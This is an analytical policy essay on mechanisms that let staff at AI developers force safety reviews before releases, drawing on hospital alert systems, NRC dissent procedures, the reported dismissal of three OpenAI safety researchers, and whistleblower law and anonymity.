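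Nobody can dismiss a forced review with a click, as they can these alarms. But reviewers can still hurry, or look less carefully because they expect to find nothing. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested something close to the second problem in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, in which people looked for particular objects in cluttered pictures. Searchers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

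Searchers therefore found about a quarter fewer of the objects when they were rare. In the earlier example, a drop of only about an eighth in the reviewers' success rate was enough to cancel the benefit of extending the trigger from 20 people to 200. The effect may be smaller in a safety review, which takes days and involves more than looking at pictures. But a developer should not assume its reviewers will be as thorough on the fortieth false alarm as on the first.

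### Tiers, feedback and a tolerable rate

Sorting alarms by severity seems to help. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One sorted its warnings into levels, and the other showed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the first hospital, where the software blocked those prescriptions, and 34% at the second. The moderately severe warnings give a fairer comparison, and doctors accepted 29% of them at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

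A developer could use tiers similarly. A concern that a model helps people make weapons would put the release on hold at once, while a concern about its tone would go to a reviewer without holding up the release. Staff would then have some reason to exaggerate, so the person doing triage would need to be able to move a concern up or down a tier.

Feedback takes little effort to give, and it reaches the person best placed to learn from it. In Girona, the platform automatically tells whoever raised a cancelled alert why the doctors cancelled it and what they think is wrong with the patient. Herrera and colleagues believe this helps staff learn, although they did not test whether later alerts improved. An engineer who hears only that her concern is "closed" can't tell whether she or the reviewers misread the evidence.

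A hospital can also agree in advance how many false alarms it will tolerate. In the United States, guidance from the American College of Surgeons has accepted that 25% to 35% of the patients whom ambulances take to a major trauma centre may not need one, so that fewer than 5% of badly injured patients go elsewhere.

Heart specialists have moved more slowly towards such a standard. Garvey and colleagues offered their 15% as a benchmark, and an editorial quoted in Cardiovascular Business recommended that hospitals track the ratio of appropriate to inappropriate alerts alongside treatment times. Limiting only false alarms would be risky, because staff can always meet the limit by raising fewer alerts. The trauma standard avoids this by also limiting missed cases.

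An AI developer could help protect staff who force a review by publishing how many reviews it expects to find nothing. If the company has announced that it expects four in five to find nothing, a manager would have a harder time calling it poor judgement when an engineer's review does so.

### Why a safety review settles less than an angiogram

The seven questions bring out what changed when hospitals removed the gatekeeper, and how much stayed the same.

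| Question | Cardiologist decides | Emergency staff call the team |
|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it? | The cardiologist on call | Emergency doctors and, in many places, ambulance crews |
| On what grounds? | The cardiologist's judgement | Symptoms and ECG signs, usually under a protocol |
| What stops? | Nothing | Sometimes the laboratory's planned work |
| Who reviews, and how fast? | The cardiologist, by phone, fax or in person | Often a doctor who checks the ECG within minutes, then the team |
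| Who decides afterwards? | The cardiologist | The cardiologist |
| What does it cost the person? | Little | Perhaps an irritated colleague |
| What counts are public? | Treatment times | Treatment times and false alarms, but seldom misses |

An angiogram usually shows within the hour whether the patient has a blocked artery that needs opening. Doctors may still disagree about what counts as a false alarm, but they are looking at the same images. Reviewers of an AI model often have less conclusive evidence. If the filter stops all twenty of Mira's chemistry questions, they will record a false alarm, but a slightly different question might get through a month after the launch. Some of a developer's recorded false alarms will therefore be real problems that nobody has found yet. The company would overestimate how often its staff are wrong, and reviewers who believed the figure would have a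 mistaken reason to be less careful.

Another problem is the small number of cases. McGill had nearly 300 alerts a year, enough to notice when a new procedure made a difference. If a developer had held ten forced reviews and two had found a real fault, the true share of justified concerns could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, which is too wide a range for setting a tolerance. Developers could pool their results if they agreed on what to count.

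Letting an emergency doctor call the team also removes a wait, whereas a forced review adds one. Doctors' willingness to call the team is therefore weak evidence that engineers would force a review.

Some concerns about a model have a quick and definite answer, such as whether the company tested the version it is about to launch. A developer could count the reviews of these concerns separately, since they are the ones that can show how often its staff are right.

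## Formal dissent at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Engineers can argue for years about whether a reactor could withstand an earthquake, because they may read the same data differently and nobody can run the test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and regulates American nuclear power plants, has two procedures for such disputes. An employee who worked on a document can formally refuse to agree to it before a manager signs it, which is called non-concurrence. Once the NRC has settled on a position, any employee can file a differing professional opinion, which normally goes to a panel of three. Under either procedure, one person can require managers to answer in writing but can't make them change their minds.

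### Non-concurrence, before a manager signs

An NRC document, such as an inspection report, goes to a list of colleagues who each record their agreement before a manager signs it. This process resembles a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, except that one refusal starts a review instead of blocking the document.

The NRC (2020) sets out the procedure in Management Directive 10.158. Employees can use it to object to a document if they wrote it, contributed to it, were assigned to review it, or were asked to concur. Other employees need a manager's permission, and contractors can't use it. Managers may not remove people from the list of those who qualify to stop them from objecting. That rule would not help Mira, the engineer with the chemistry transcripts, because nobody gave her a part in approving the release.

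The employee normally has to try an informal discussion first. If that fails, the employee fills in Form 757 with the reasons for the objection and a proposed alternative. The programme's manager checks that the employee is eligible and may try to broker a quick settlement. If they don't reach a settlement, the employee's supervisor comments, and a coordinator summarises the issues and lets the employee correct the summary, so that the NRC answers the objection the employee actually made. An employee who wants a written evaluation has to tick a box asking for one.

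The coordinator is supposed to be neutral, but the senior manager who picks the coordinator and approves the answer is normally one level above the person signing the document, and may well care about the schedule too. A better safeguard is that the completed form goes back to everyone on the list, and those who have already agreed may withdraw their agreement. A colleague who had kept a doubt private then learns that someone else shares it.

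The signer may normally sign the document only after the evaluation is complete and the senior manager has approved it. In rare cases the signer may go ahead sooner, after coordinating with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the programme. Non-concurrence therefore lets an employee force a review and usually delay the document until the review ends. No published procedure at OpenAI or Anthropic gives an ordinary employee that power. After the review, the NRC can issue the document even if the employee still objects.

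Employees can also ask to have their names removed from the list, which is easier for those who want to avoid trouble. The supervisor must tell the signer about the disagreement, but no formal review follows and the official copy does not mention the employee.

### Differing professional opinions, after the decision

Management Directive 10.159, which the NRC (2023) last revised in full in July 2023, covers dissent from positions the agency has already adopted. Nearly all employees can use it, whether or not they worked on the matter, and so can contractors. On Form 680, the submitter describes the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it and how much that matters for safety, and may list suitable panel members in order of preference. Someone who wants confidentiality can submit through a manager who agrees to be a go-between. The programme does not accept wholly anonymous opinions.

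The panel normally includes one person from the submitter's list. Its chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and can't be the submitter's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the NRC excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel should ignore the submitter's qualifications and motives. It can seek help from outside experts, such as those at national laboratories.

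The panel only advises. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document makes the decision and has to explain it in writing. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the NRC's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners who head the agency. The decision on appeal is final, and nobody can raise the same issue again without significant new information. An AI developer could use a similar rule to stop staff from vetoing a release through repeated holds.

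Filing an opinion does not suspend the agency position it disputes. Managers are supposed to act on a submission that appears to show an immediate danger, but otherwise the agency carries on as before. The 2023 directive allowed 135 business days to reach a decision, with 10 for screening, 10 for an informal settlement, 10 to form a panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision itself. It allowed another 15 to file an appeal and 77 to answer it, so an appealed case could last almost eleven months even if it met every goal.

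With either procedure, the employee can ask the NRC to publish the file when the case is over, but managers decide whether to do so and what to black out.

### Michael Peck and the faults near Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both procedures. The plant's owner had studied several nearby faults, including one discovered in 2008. Peck concluded that three of them could shake the reactors harder than the plant's licence allowed for. He objected through a non-concurrence in 2012, and in July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion in which he argued that the reactors should not run until the owner had resolved the problem.

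The NRC held that an earlier analysis of a larger fault, the Hosgri, already covered shaking that strong. Peck replied that the Hosgri analysis used less cautious assumptions and that the licence required a stricter comparison. So the two sides agreed on much of the geology but disagreed about which standard applied.

The panel found no significant safety problem, and the official responsible for the decision agreed. Peck appealed, and the executive director rejected the appeal in September 2014, about 14 months after Peck had filed his dissent. The reactors kept running during those 14 months.

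No large earthquake has tested the plant, so nobody can tell whether Peck raised a false alarm or the NRC missed a real danger. But Peck got a reasoned answer from people who had to engage with his argument, and the NRC published the file so outside engineers could judge it. The case also shows why a hold is harder to justify once a decision is in force. Stopping two reactors for 14 months over a disputed reading of a licence would have been very expensive, while delaying an unsigned report usually costs far less.

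### Much shorter deadlines since March 2026

The NRC cut its target times for handling formal dissent in March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), a non-concurrence had typically taken 59 business days, and the agency now aims for 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 business days to 11 to 21. The article does not describe any change to who may file or how the NRC chooses a panel, so the two older directives remain the best guide to the rest of the procedure.

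The agency expects to save time in three ways. A new screening tool ranks each case by its importance for safety, staff check whether the NRC has already dealt with the issue, and the people assigned to a case work on nothing else until it is finished, rather than fitting it in around their normal jobs as they did before. Mike King, the executive director, said many disputes were not very significant for safety and that the agency did not want to "spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important".

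King's argument has support outside the agency. Congress had told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act to keep any delay proportionate to the safety significance of the disagreement. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended that the NRC continue to scale its responses to safety significance.

Two trial cases, both non-concurrences, took an average of 7.5 business days. That is encouraging about speed, but two cases are almost no evidence of whether reviewers still find the errors. The change is much more drastic for panels. A panel once had 75 business days for its report alone, and now the whole case should take no more than 21. Having members work full time will make up some of the lost time, but it won't help much if they need an outside laboratory to redo an analysis.

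The screening tool ranks cases by how much each issue matters for safety, which is often what the dissenter and colleagues disagree about.

The new deadlines arrived while the NRC was rewriting many of its rules under an executive order. In September 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about those changes, and for management's replies. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. A written objection can therefore be useful even if the agency rejects it, because people who oversee the agency can ask to see it.

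### Few cases, and little data on what they change

King told Nuclear News that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Use was probably higher in the past, since an NRC poster charts non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that runs to 25 a year.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, staff formally dispute no more than about one decision in 200. The 20 people watching for bad releases in the earlier example triggered a review of more than one release in five. The NRC has not had the flood of reviews that a company might fear. Its staff must first try an informal discussion and then submit a detailed form under their own name or a go-between's. These requirements discourage casual objections and perhaps some serious ones.

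Harrison (2018) reviewed both procedures for the NRC in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*. He gathered more than 400 concerns from earlier assessments, written comments and interviews with managers, staff and outsiders. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not confirm or refute the other concerns, which included doubts about the reviewers' independence and the quality of their work.

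Neither King's account nor Harrison's main findings include the share of cases that changed a decision. The NRC could calculate it for non-concurrences, because each form's cover sheet records whether the employee agreed in the end, accepted some changes but still objected, or objected throughout, and whether the agency withdrew the document. Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the procedures would be worth keeping even if they never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to be heard and answered. That may be reason enough for a public agency, but a company delaying a release needs a stronger one, because a review that never changes anything avoids no loss.

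Harrison also found that senior managers closely agreed on keeping the procedures open to everyone then eligible. They preferred to resolve minor cases faster. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration accepted non-concurrences only on its management directives, and only for serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. That keeps out trivial objections, but employees must prove a concern is serious before anyone has investigated it.

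### What happened to people who dissented

The NRC forbids retaliation against employees who dissent. Managers may not hold an employee responsible for the delay a non-concurrence causes, and they should adjust the document's schedule to allow time for the review. Employees can prepare their objections during working hours. Anyone who discourages a colleague from using either procedure may face discipline.

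Many of those who used the procedures reported being punished. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey from a report by the NRC's enforcement office. Three-quarters of the participants reported poor performance reviews after they objected, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had missed a promotion because they objected. A quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

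With so few cases a year, these percentages probably describe only dozens of people. Some of them may have deserved a poor review anyway, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey. But the inspector general, who investigates complaints independently of the managers involved, substantiated several claims about performance reviews. The enforcement office also pointed out that believing dissent is risky can keep people quiet, whether or not the belief is true.

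Surveys of the wider workforce suggest that many NRC staff believed formal dissent would harm their careers. In 2015 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* reported that nearly a fifth of staff expected filing a differing professional opinion to harm the filer's career, and only a minority believed it would do no harm. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, from the same organisation, a longstanding critic of the agency, reported that only 15% would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion and that 53% thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The 53% figure may be closer to what staff really felt, because people are often readier to admit that others are afraid than that they are afraid themselves.

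The agency has long known about such problems. In its *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process*, the inspector general recommended that managers define what they expected of the procedure and explain it to staff. In January 2018 the NRC circulated a study of retaliation by Renee Pedersen, who had run both programmes for many years and retired that month. Lochbaum (2018) requested the study under freedom of information law and described it to the public in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Congress then required the NRC to report on how it was carrying out the recommendations that followed.

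One remedy that both directives list, a grievance procedure under the staff union's agreement with the agency, may have weakened since. In August 2025 the NRC (2025) removed references to that agreement from the directive that governs its other directives, citing an executive order on federal labour relations. The inspector general and the US Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles whistleblower complaints, do not depend on the union.

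The table puts the seven questions to both procedures, with the 2026 deadlines.

| Question | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it? | Employees with a part in the document | Nearly any employee or contractor |
| On what grounds? | Disagreement with a draft | Disagreement with an adopted position |
| What stops? | The signing of the document | Nothing automatically |
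| Who reviews, and how fast? | A coordinator and a senior manager; 11 to 15 business days | A panel, normally of three; 11 to 21 business days for the whole case |
| Who decides afterwards? | Managers responsible for the document | The head of the responsible office, with an appeal |
| What does it cost the person? | Retaliation is forbidden, but many dissenters reported it | The same, though a go-between can protect the person's name |
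| What counts are public? | Approximate use and typical times | Approximate use and target times |

### What an AI developer could copy

The NRC disputes resemble disputes over an AI model more closely than the cases of a faulty seatbelt or a blocked artery do. Peck and the panel had much the same information but disagreed about what it meant. Two safety researchers could similarly disagree about whether five dangerous answers in twenty are tolerable if the model's output passes through an untested filter.

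AI developers could easily copy the NRC's practice of letting the dissenter propose a reviewer. One sympathetic member can't outvote the other two on the panel, but can notice when they have misunderstood the objection. A developer could also use OpenAI's dissent report, which relies on someone assigned to look for flaws, though that person may never think of the flaw an engineer has already found.

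A written reply would also change Mira's position. The executive who told herself that the filter "probably" covers the problem would have to sign a statement explaining why, and everyone else who had approved the release would read it. If customers later bypassed the filter, the company could look up what it had known and who had judged the risk acceptable.

A developer could copy the hold by keeping a list of people who must agree, as the NRC does. Before each release, it could ask everyone who had tested the model to approve the same short safety document, and any refusal would start a review. That would work better than waiting for people to volunteer objections, because testers would have to answer. The developer would also need to let people outside the list object, or it would exclude engineers like Mira.

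Time is a bigger obstacle. Fifteen business days is three weeks, so a non-concurrence filed six days before a launch could delay it by about two weeks. Even a review that took the average time of the two trial cases would run past the launch date. The NRC's old pace of 59 business days would be far too slow for a company that releases a new model every few months. A developer would need reviewers who could start the day a non-concurrence was filed, and would have to ask testers for their approval well before the launch.

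The NRC also has no product to sell. When it delays a document, the plant's owner may lose money, but the manager who signs has no customers to lose. At an AI developer, the person answering the objection may own shares whose value depends on the launch. Political pressure to license reactors faster has narrowed this difference.

NRC employees can take a complaint to investigators outside their chain of command, while staff at AI developers depend more on company promises and a patchwork of laws. Even with those investigators available, three-quarters of surveyed NRC dissenters reported poor performance reviews, so a developer should not expect a written ban on retaliation to be enough. The developer could have someone outside the dissenter's management check all of the dissenter's appraisals and promotion decisions for a year or two after a forced review, even if the dissenter doesn't complain.

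## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the law on retaliation

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accuses them of mishandling sensitive information, while they link the dismissals to their safety work. Nobody has reported that any of them tried to stop a release. But an OpenAI engineer considering delaying one will probably remember what happened to them, whatever the company has promised in writing.

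### What each side says

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni worked on the same investigation and on commitments between companies to keep building models whose reasoning people can monitor. Wang co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases.

Each researcher gives a different account of why OpenAI dismissed them, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues write in their joint letter that she had been helping with recruiting and had the executive's permission, and that she later asked the IT department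 to remove her access, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also says that he kept his managers informed about his work with other companies and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI calls the matter a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct but has not published the details.

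Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter from members of Congress about the case. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. They also deny being the source of a September article about Astra in *The Information*, and say the article undermined their work.

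OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have made its answers public.

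The lawmakers' letter also describes an earlier warning that is more relevant to forced reviews. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers write that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

If that account is right, two people raised a specific concern that a reviewer could have checked, and the people who answered them were worried about the schedule. A rule that let any employee force a review of a test, as well as of a release, would have given those two an answer from someone else while there was still time to fix the monitoring.

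### What outsiders can establish

The reasons OpenAI has given all concern how the three researchers handled information. The two sides disagree about what the rules were, whether anyone broke them, and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. An outsider would need the messages, the policies in force last summer, and a record of how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things to settle this, and none of these are public.

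The known details fit either account. According to the researchers' letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself. That makes the company's talk of "clear policies" less convincing, but it also makes it harder for Korbak to show that he stayed within them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes him as the contact for both outside evaluators in that investigation, so talking to Redwood was probably part of his job. Disappearing messages might hide a leak or be an ordinary precaution among people who discuss security flaws. Messages that could have cleared or incriminated the researchers may be gone.

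A similar dispute took place in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said OpenAI had objected to a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Safety staff deal with outsiders more than most engineers do, so a strict information policy would catch them more often even if it were applied fairly, which could explain why the two episodes look like a pattern.

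There is also little evidence that colleagues now hold back, and it comes from the three researchers, who no longer work at OpenAI. OpenAI could check by having an outside organisation survey staff anonymously. But any such fear doesn't depend on whether OpenAI or the researchers are right about the dismissals. The letter points out that if behaviour that was normal last month can now end in dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. That remains true even if OpenAI has good legal or privacy reasons for not explaining its decision.

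### Whom the law protects, and for what

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, sets out the main rules. California's SB 53 applies to companies that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Its special protection covers employees in California who are responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

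Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. They must update whoever made the report every month and brief their officers and directors every quarter. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report concerns, compared OpenAI's policy with these duties in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It found no explicit commitment to either the monthly updates or the quarterly briefings, though OpenAI may provide both in practice. The policy does seem to open the anonymous channel to all employees, which is more than the law requires.

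An employee punished for a protected report can sue under SB 53, ask the court to intervene while the case continues, and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action even without the report.

Mira, the engineer with the chemistry transcripts, builds customer-service tools, so SB 53's special protection probably doesn't cover her. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. If Mira had good reason to think that launching an untested version broke her company's framework, and so SB 53, the older law would protect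 her when she reported it. If the framework allowed the launch, she would have much less protection, however dangerous the model's answers were.

SB 53 probably covers the three OpenAI researchers' jobs, but METR and Redwood are not among the recipients it lists for protected reports. Even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak for what he told METR, he might have no claim under SB 53 unless he could connect the dismissal to something he had reported to a manager or a public authority.

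In the European Union, companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. The promise covers dismissal, poor performance reviews and a hostile workplace. Since August 2026, workers whose contracts fall under EU law can also rely on the EU's Whistleblower Directive when they report breaches of the AI Act. The directive requires the employer to prove that a punishment had nothing to do with the report. It gives a company seven days to acknowledge an internal report and up to three months to give feedback, which is slow for a product launch.

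New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen say it closely resembles SB 53 but requires faster incident reports and more detailed safety frameworks. New York's general labour law may matter more to someone like Mira. It protects any employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if that danger is not catastrophic.

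At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. AIWI noted in January 2026 that Congress had not passed it, and it does not appear to have passed since. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they report only inside their company. This gap in existing federal law matters for forced reviews because a request for one is an internal report.

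| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Staff responsible for the most serious risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected breach of any law | Lawsuit and penalties |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers and contractors under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | Set by national law; the employer must disprove retaliation |
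| New York labour law | Employees and contractors | A breach of law, or a danger to public health or safety | Lawsuit, reinstatement and back pay |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws, breaches of law and dangers to the public | Reinstatement and double back pay |

These laws protect people who pass on information, but they don't let anyone delay a release. If Mira reported her transcripts to the Attorney General six days before the launch, the company could not lawfully punish her for a protected report, but it could still launch on schedule. The EU code comes closest to a delay, since it recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release, but an employee who finds a problem on the last day can't extend that period.

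The laws might not fully protect someone who forced a review either. A manager could say he marked Mira down for the missed launch date, not for what she reported. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission prohibits managers from holding a dissenter responsible for the resulting delay, and a developer could adopt the same rule without waiting for a new law.

### Why people keep quiet

Fear of dismissal is only part of the reason why employees stay silent. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full time in fields such as finance, consulting and media while studying for a business degree. Of these, 85% said that they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They gave these reasons, and could give more than one:

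- 30% feared that others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer.
- 27.5% feared damaging a relationship.
- 25% thought speaking up would change nothing.
- 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion.
- 20% worried about harming someone else.

Forty business students are a small and unusual sample, and people may not remember accurately why they kept quiet years ago. But the pattern is similar to that in the Melbourne hospitals, where staff who didn't call the emergency team mostly gave social reasons. A law against retaliation helps with the fear of punishment, but it can't stop colleagues from thinking Mira is difficult. A forced review does more for people who think speaking up is useless, because it guarantees that someone will look at their evidence.

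Staff can feel unsafe speaking up even when a company has formal channels for it. For *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007), Detert and Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at a large technology company that had an ombudsman and grievance procedures. About half still felt it was unsafe to speak up or challenge established ways of working. They saw the personal risk as immediate and certain, and the benefit to the company as distant. An engineer deciding whether to force a safety review faces much the same choice, because the launch team will be annoyed right away and the harm she prevents may never be seen.

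### How often internal reporters suffer for it

AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that internal reporters account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people tell their own company first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if reporting internally and going to a regulator were equally risky. If 95% of all reporters reported only internally, a 90% share of the cases would mean that internal reporting was the safer route.

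Surveys give a better idea of the risk of retaliation because they include people who never went to court. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed about 42,000 of them for *Blowing the Whistle*. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and thought others knew it, about a third said they had faced threats or reprisals. In 2020 the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* found that 79% of American workers who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% three years earlier. Retaliation is unlikely to have increased that much in three years, so part of the rise probably reflects who answered and what they counted as retaliation.

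Rates are higher still in famous cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among the identified employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. These employees had publicly accused their employers of serious crimes, which is much more hostile than asking for a filter to be tested. Still, even the lowest of these rates, one in three, would make most engineers hesitate to report a result they weren't sure of.

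Legal advice to whistleblowers may also keep them from using an internal trigger. AIWI tells staff to consult an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern, and cites the National Whistleblower Center's advice to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. This is sensible for someone who may end up in court, but a regulator can't put Mira's launch on hold. If the most worried employees follow the advice, the company will be less likely to hear the concerns it most needs to check.

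### Anonymity when only a few people know

Leaving a name off a request for a safety review is easier than hiding who filed it. Suppose a manager knows only that the request came from one of the six engineers who build the customer-service tools. The manager has a one-in-six chance of guessing which one, or one in three if only three of them have tried the new model. If the engineer who filed had already mentioned the problem to the manager, the manager doesn't need to guess. The common advice to talk to colleagues before filing therefore makes it harder to stay anonymous, and a developer should tell staff at the start that they have to choose between anonymity and talking to colleagues first.

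Reviewers can protect the person who raised the concern by reproducing the problem themselves. If they run their own long conversations with the model and give the launch team those transcripts, the evidence no longer suggests that the concern came from someone who works on customer service. They can still question Mira through an anonymous channel. But reviewers can't disguise the source of some concerns, because only one or two people have ever seen the faulty part of the system.

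A company could also start some reviews at random. Suppose staff trigger reviews of ten updates in every hundred, and the company randomly picks another ten without saying which are which. Staff then requested only half of the reviews, so the chance that any particular one of the six engineers asked for a given review falls from one in six to one in twelve. The random reviews also let the company measure how often releases that worried nobody have faults, which it can't otherwise do.

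An experiment at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer suggests that being able to deny having complained makes workers much more willing to report abuse. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers by phone about their managers. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of the answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had made one. Reports of threatening behaviour rose by about 45%, from a base of 9.9%, and reports of physical harassment nearly quadrupled, from 1.5%. Removing the information that identified a worker's team made no significant difference. Software engineers worried about a model are in a very different situation from factory workers afraid of a supervisor, but both have to consider what happens if someone traces a complaint to them.

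Anonymity also depends on the company not trying to find out who filed. A developer controls its employees' laptops, accounts and access logs, and OpenAI reportedly even checked personal phones in its investigation. A policy should therefore forbid managers from trying to identify who requested a review, and name someone outside the launch team who must approve any exception, such as an investigation of a suspected leak.

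### Sending a concern to several people, or outside the company

If Mira can send her transcripts to only one office, one person who is careless or has a conflict of interest can keep them from being considered. Suppose each recipient wrongly dismisses a sound concern 30% of the time. If three recipients judge independently, the chance that all three dismiss it is under 3%. But people who share a task may each leave it to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The company should make one recipient responsible for answering and give the others the power to reopen the case.

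Independence matters more than the number of people. Three managers who all answer to the head of the product will probably make the same mistake. An outside evaluator is more useful because the launch doesn't affect their bonus or promotion.

OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 November, when it announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors. One of the four is METR, so the dismissed researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR has not come true. But the arrangement does little for an employee with a private concern. NPR reports that Apollo Research, another of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. The assessors also have no access to the company's internal Slack. OpenAI says the assessors can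 ask to speak to more employees, no standards for such work exist yet, and it expects the relationships to deepen.

If an engineer contacts an assessor under these terms, the company may learn who she is before she has explained her concern. An anonymous internal line would be better. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw. He has an obvious grievance, but the restriction on contact is in the arrangement Apollo described.

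A better rule would name the assessors whom any employee may contact, list what the employee may share with them, and state that such contact does not breach confidentiality. The assessors would sign the same confidentiality terms as employees, so company secrets would be no less safe than before. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, and this rule would provide them. It would also help OpenAI, because anyone who went beyond it would have a much weaker defence.

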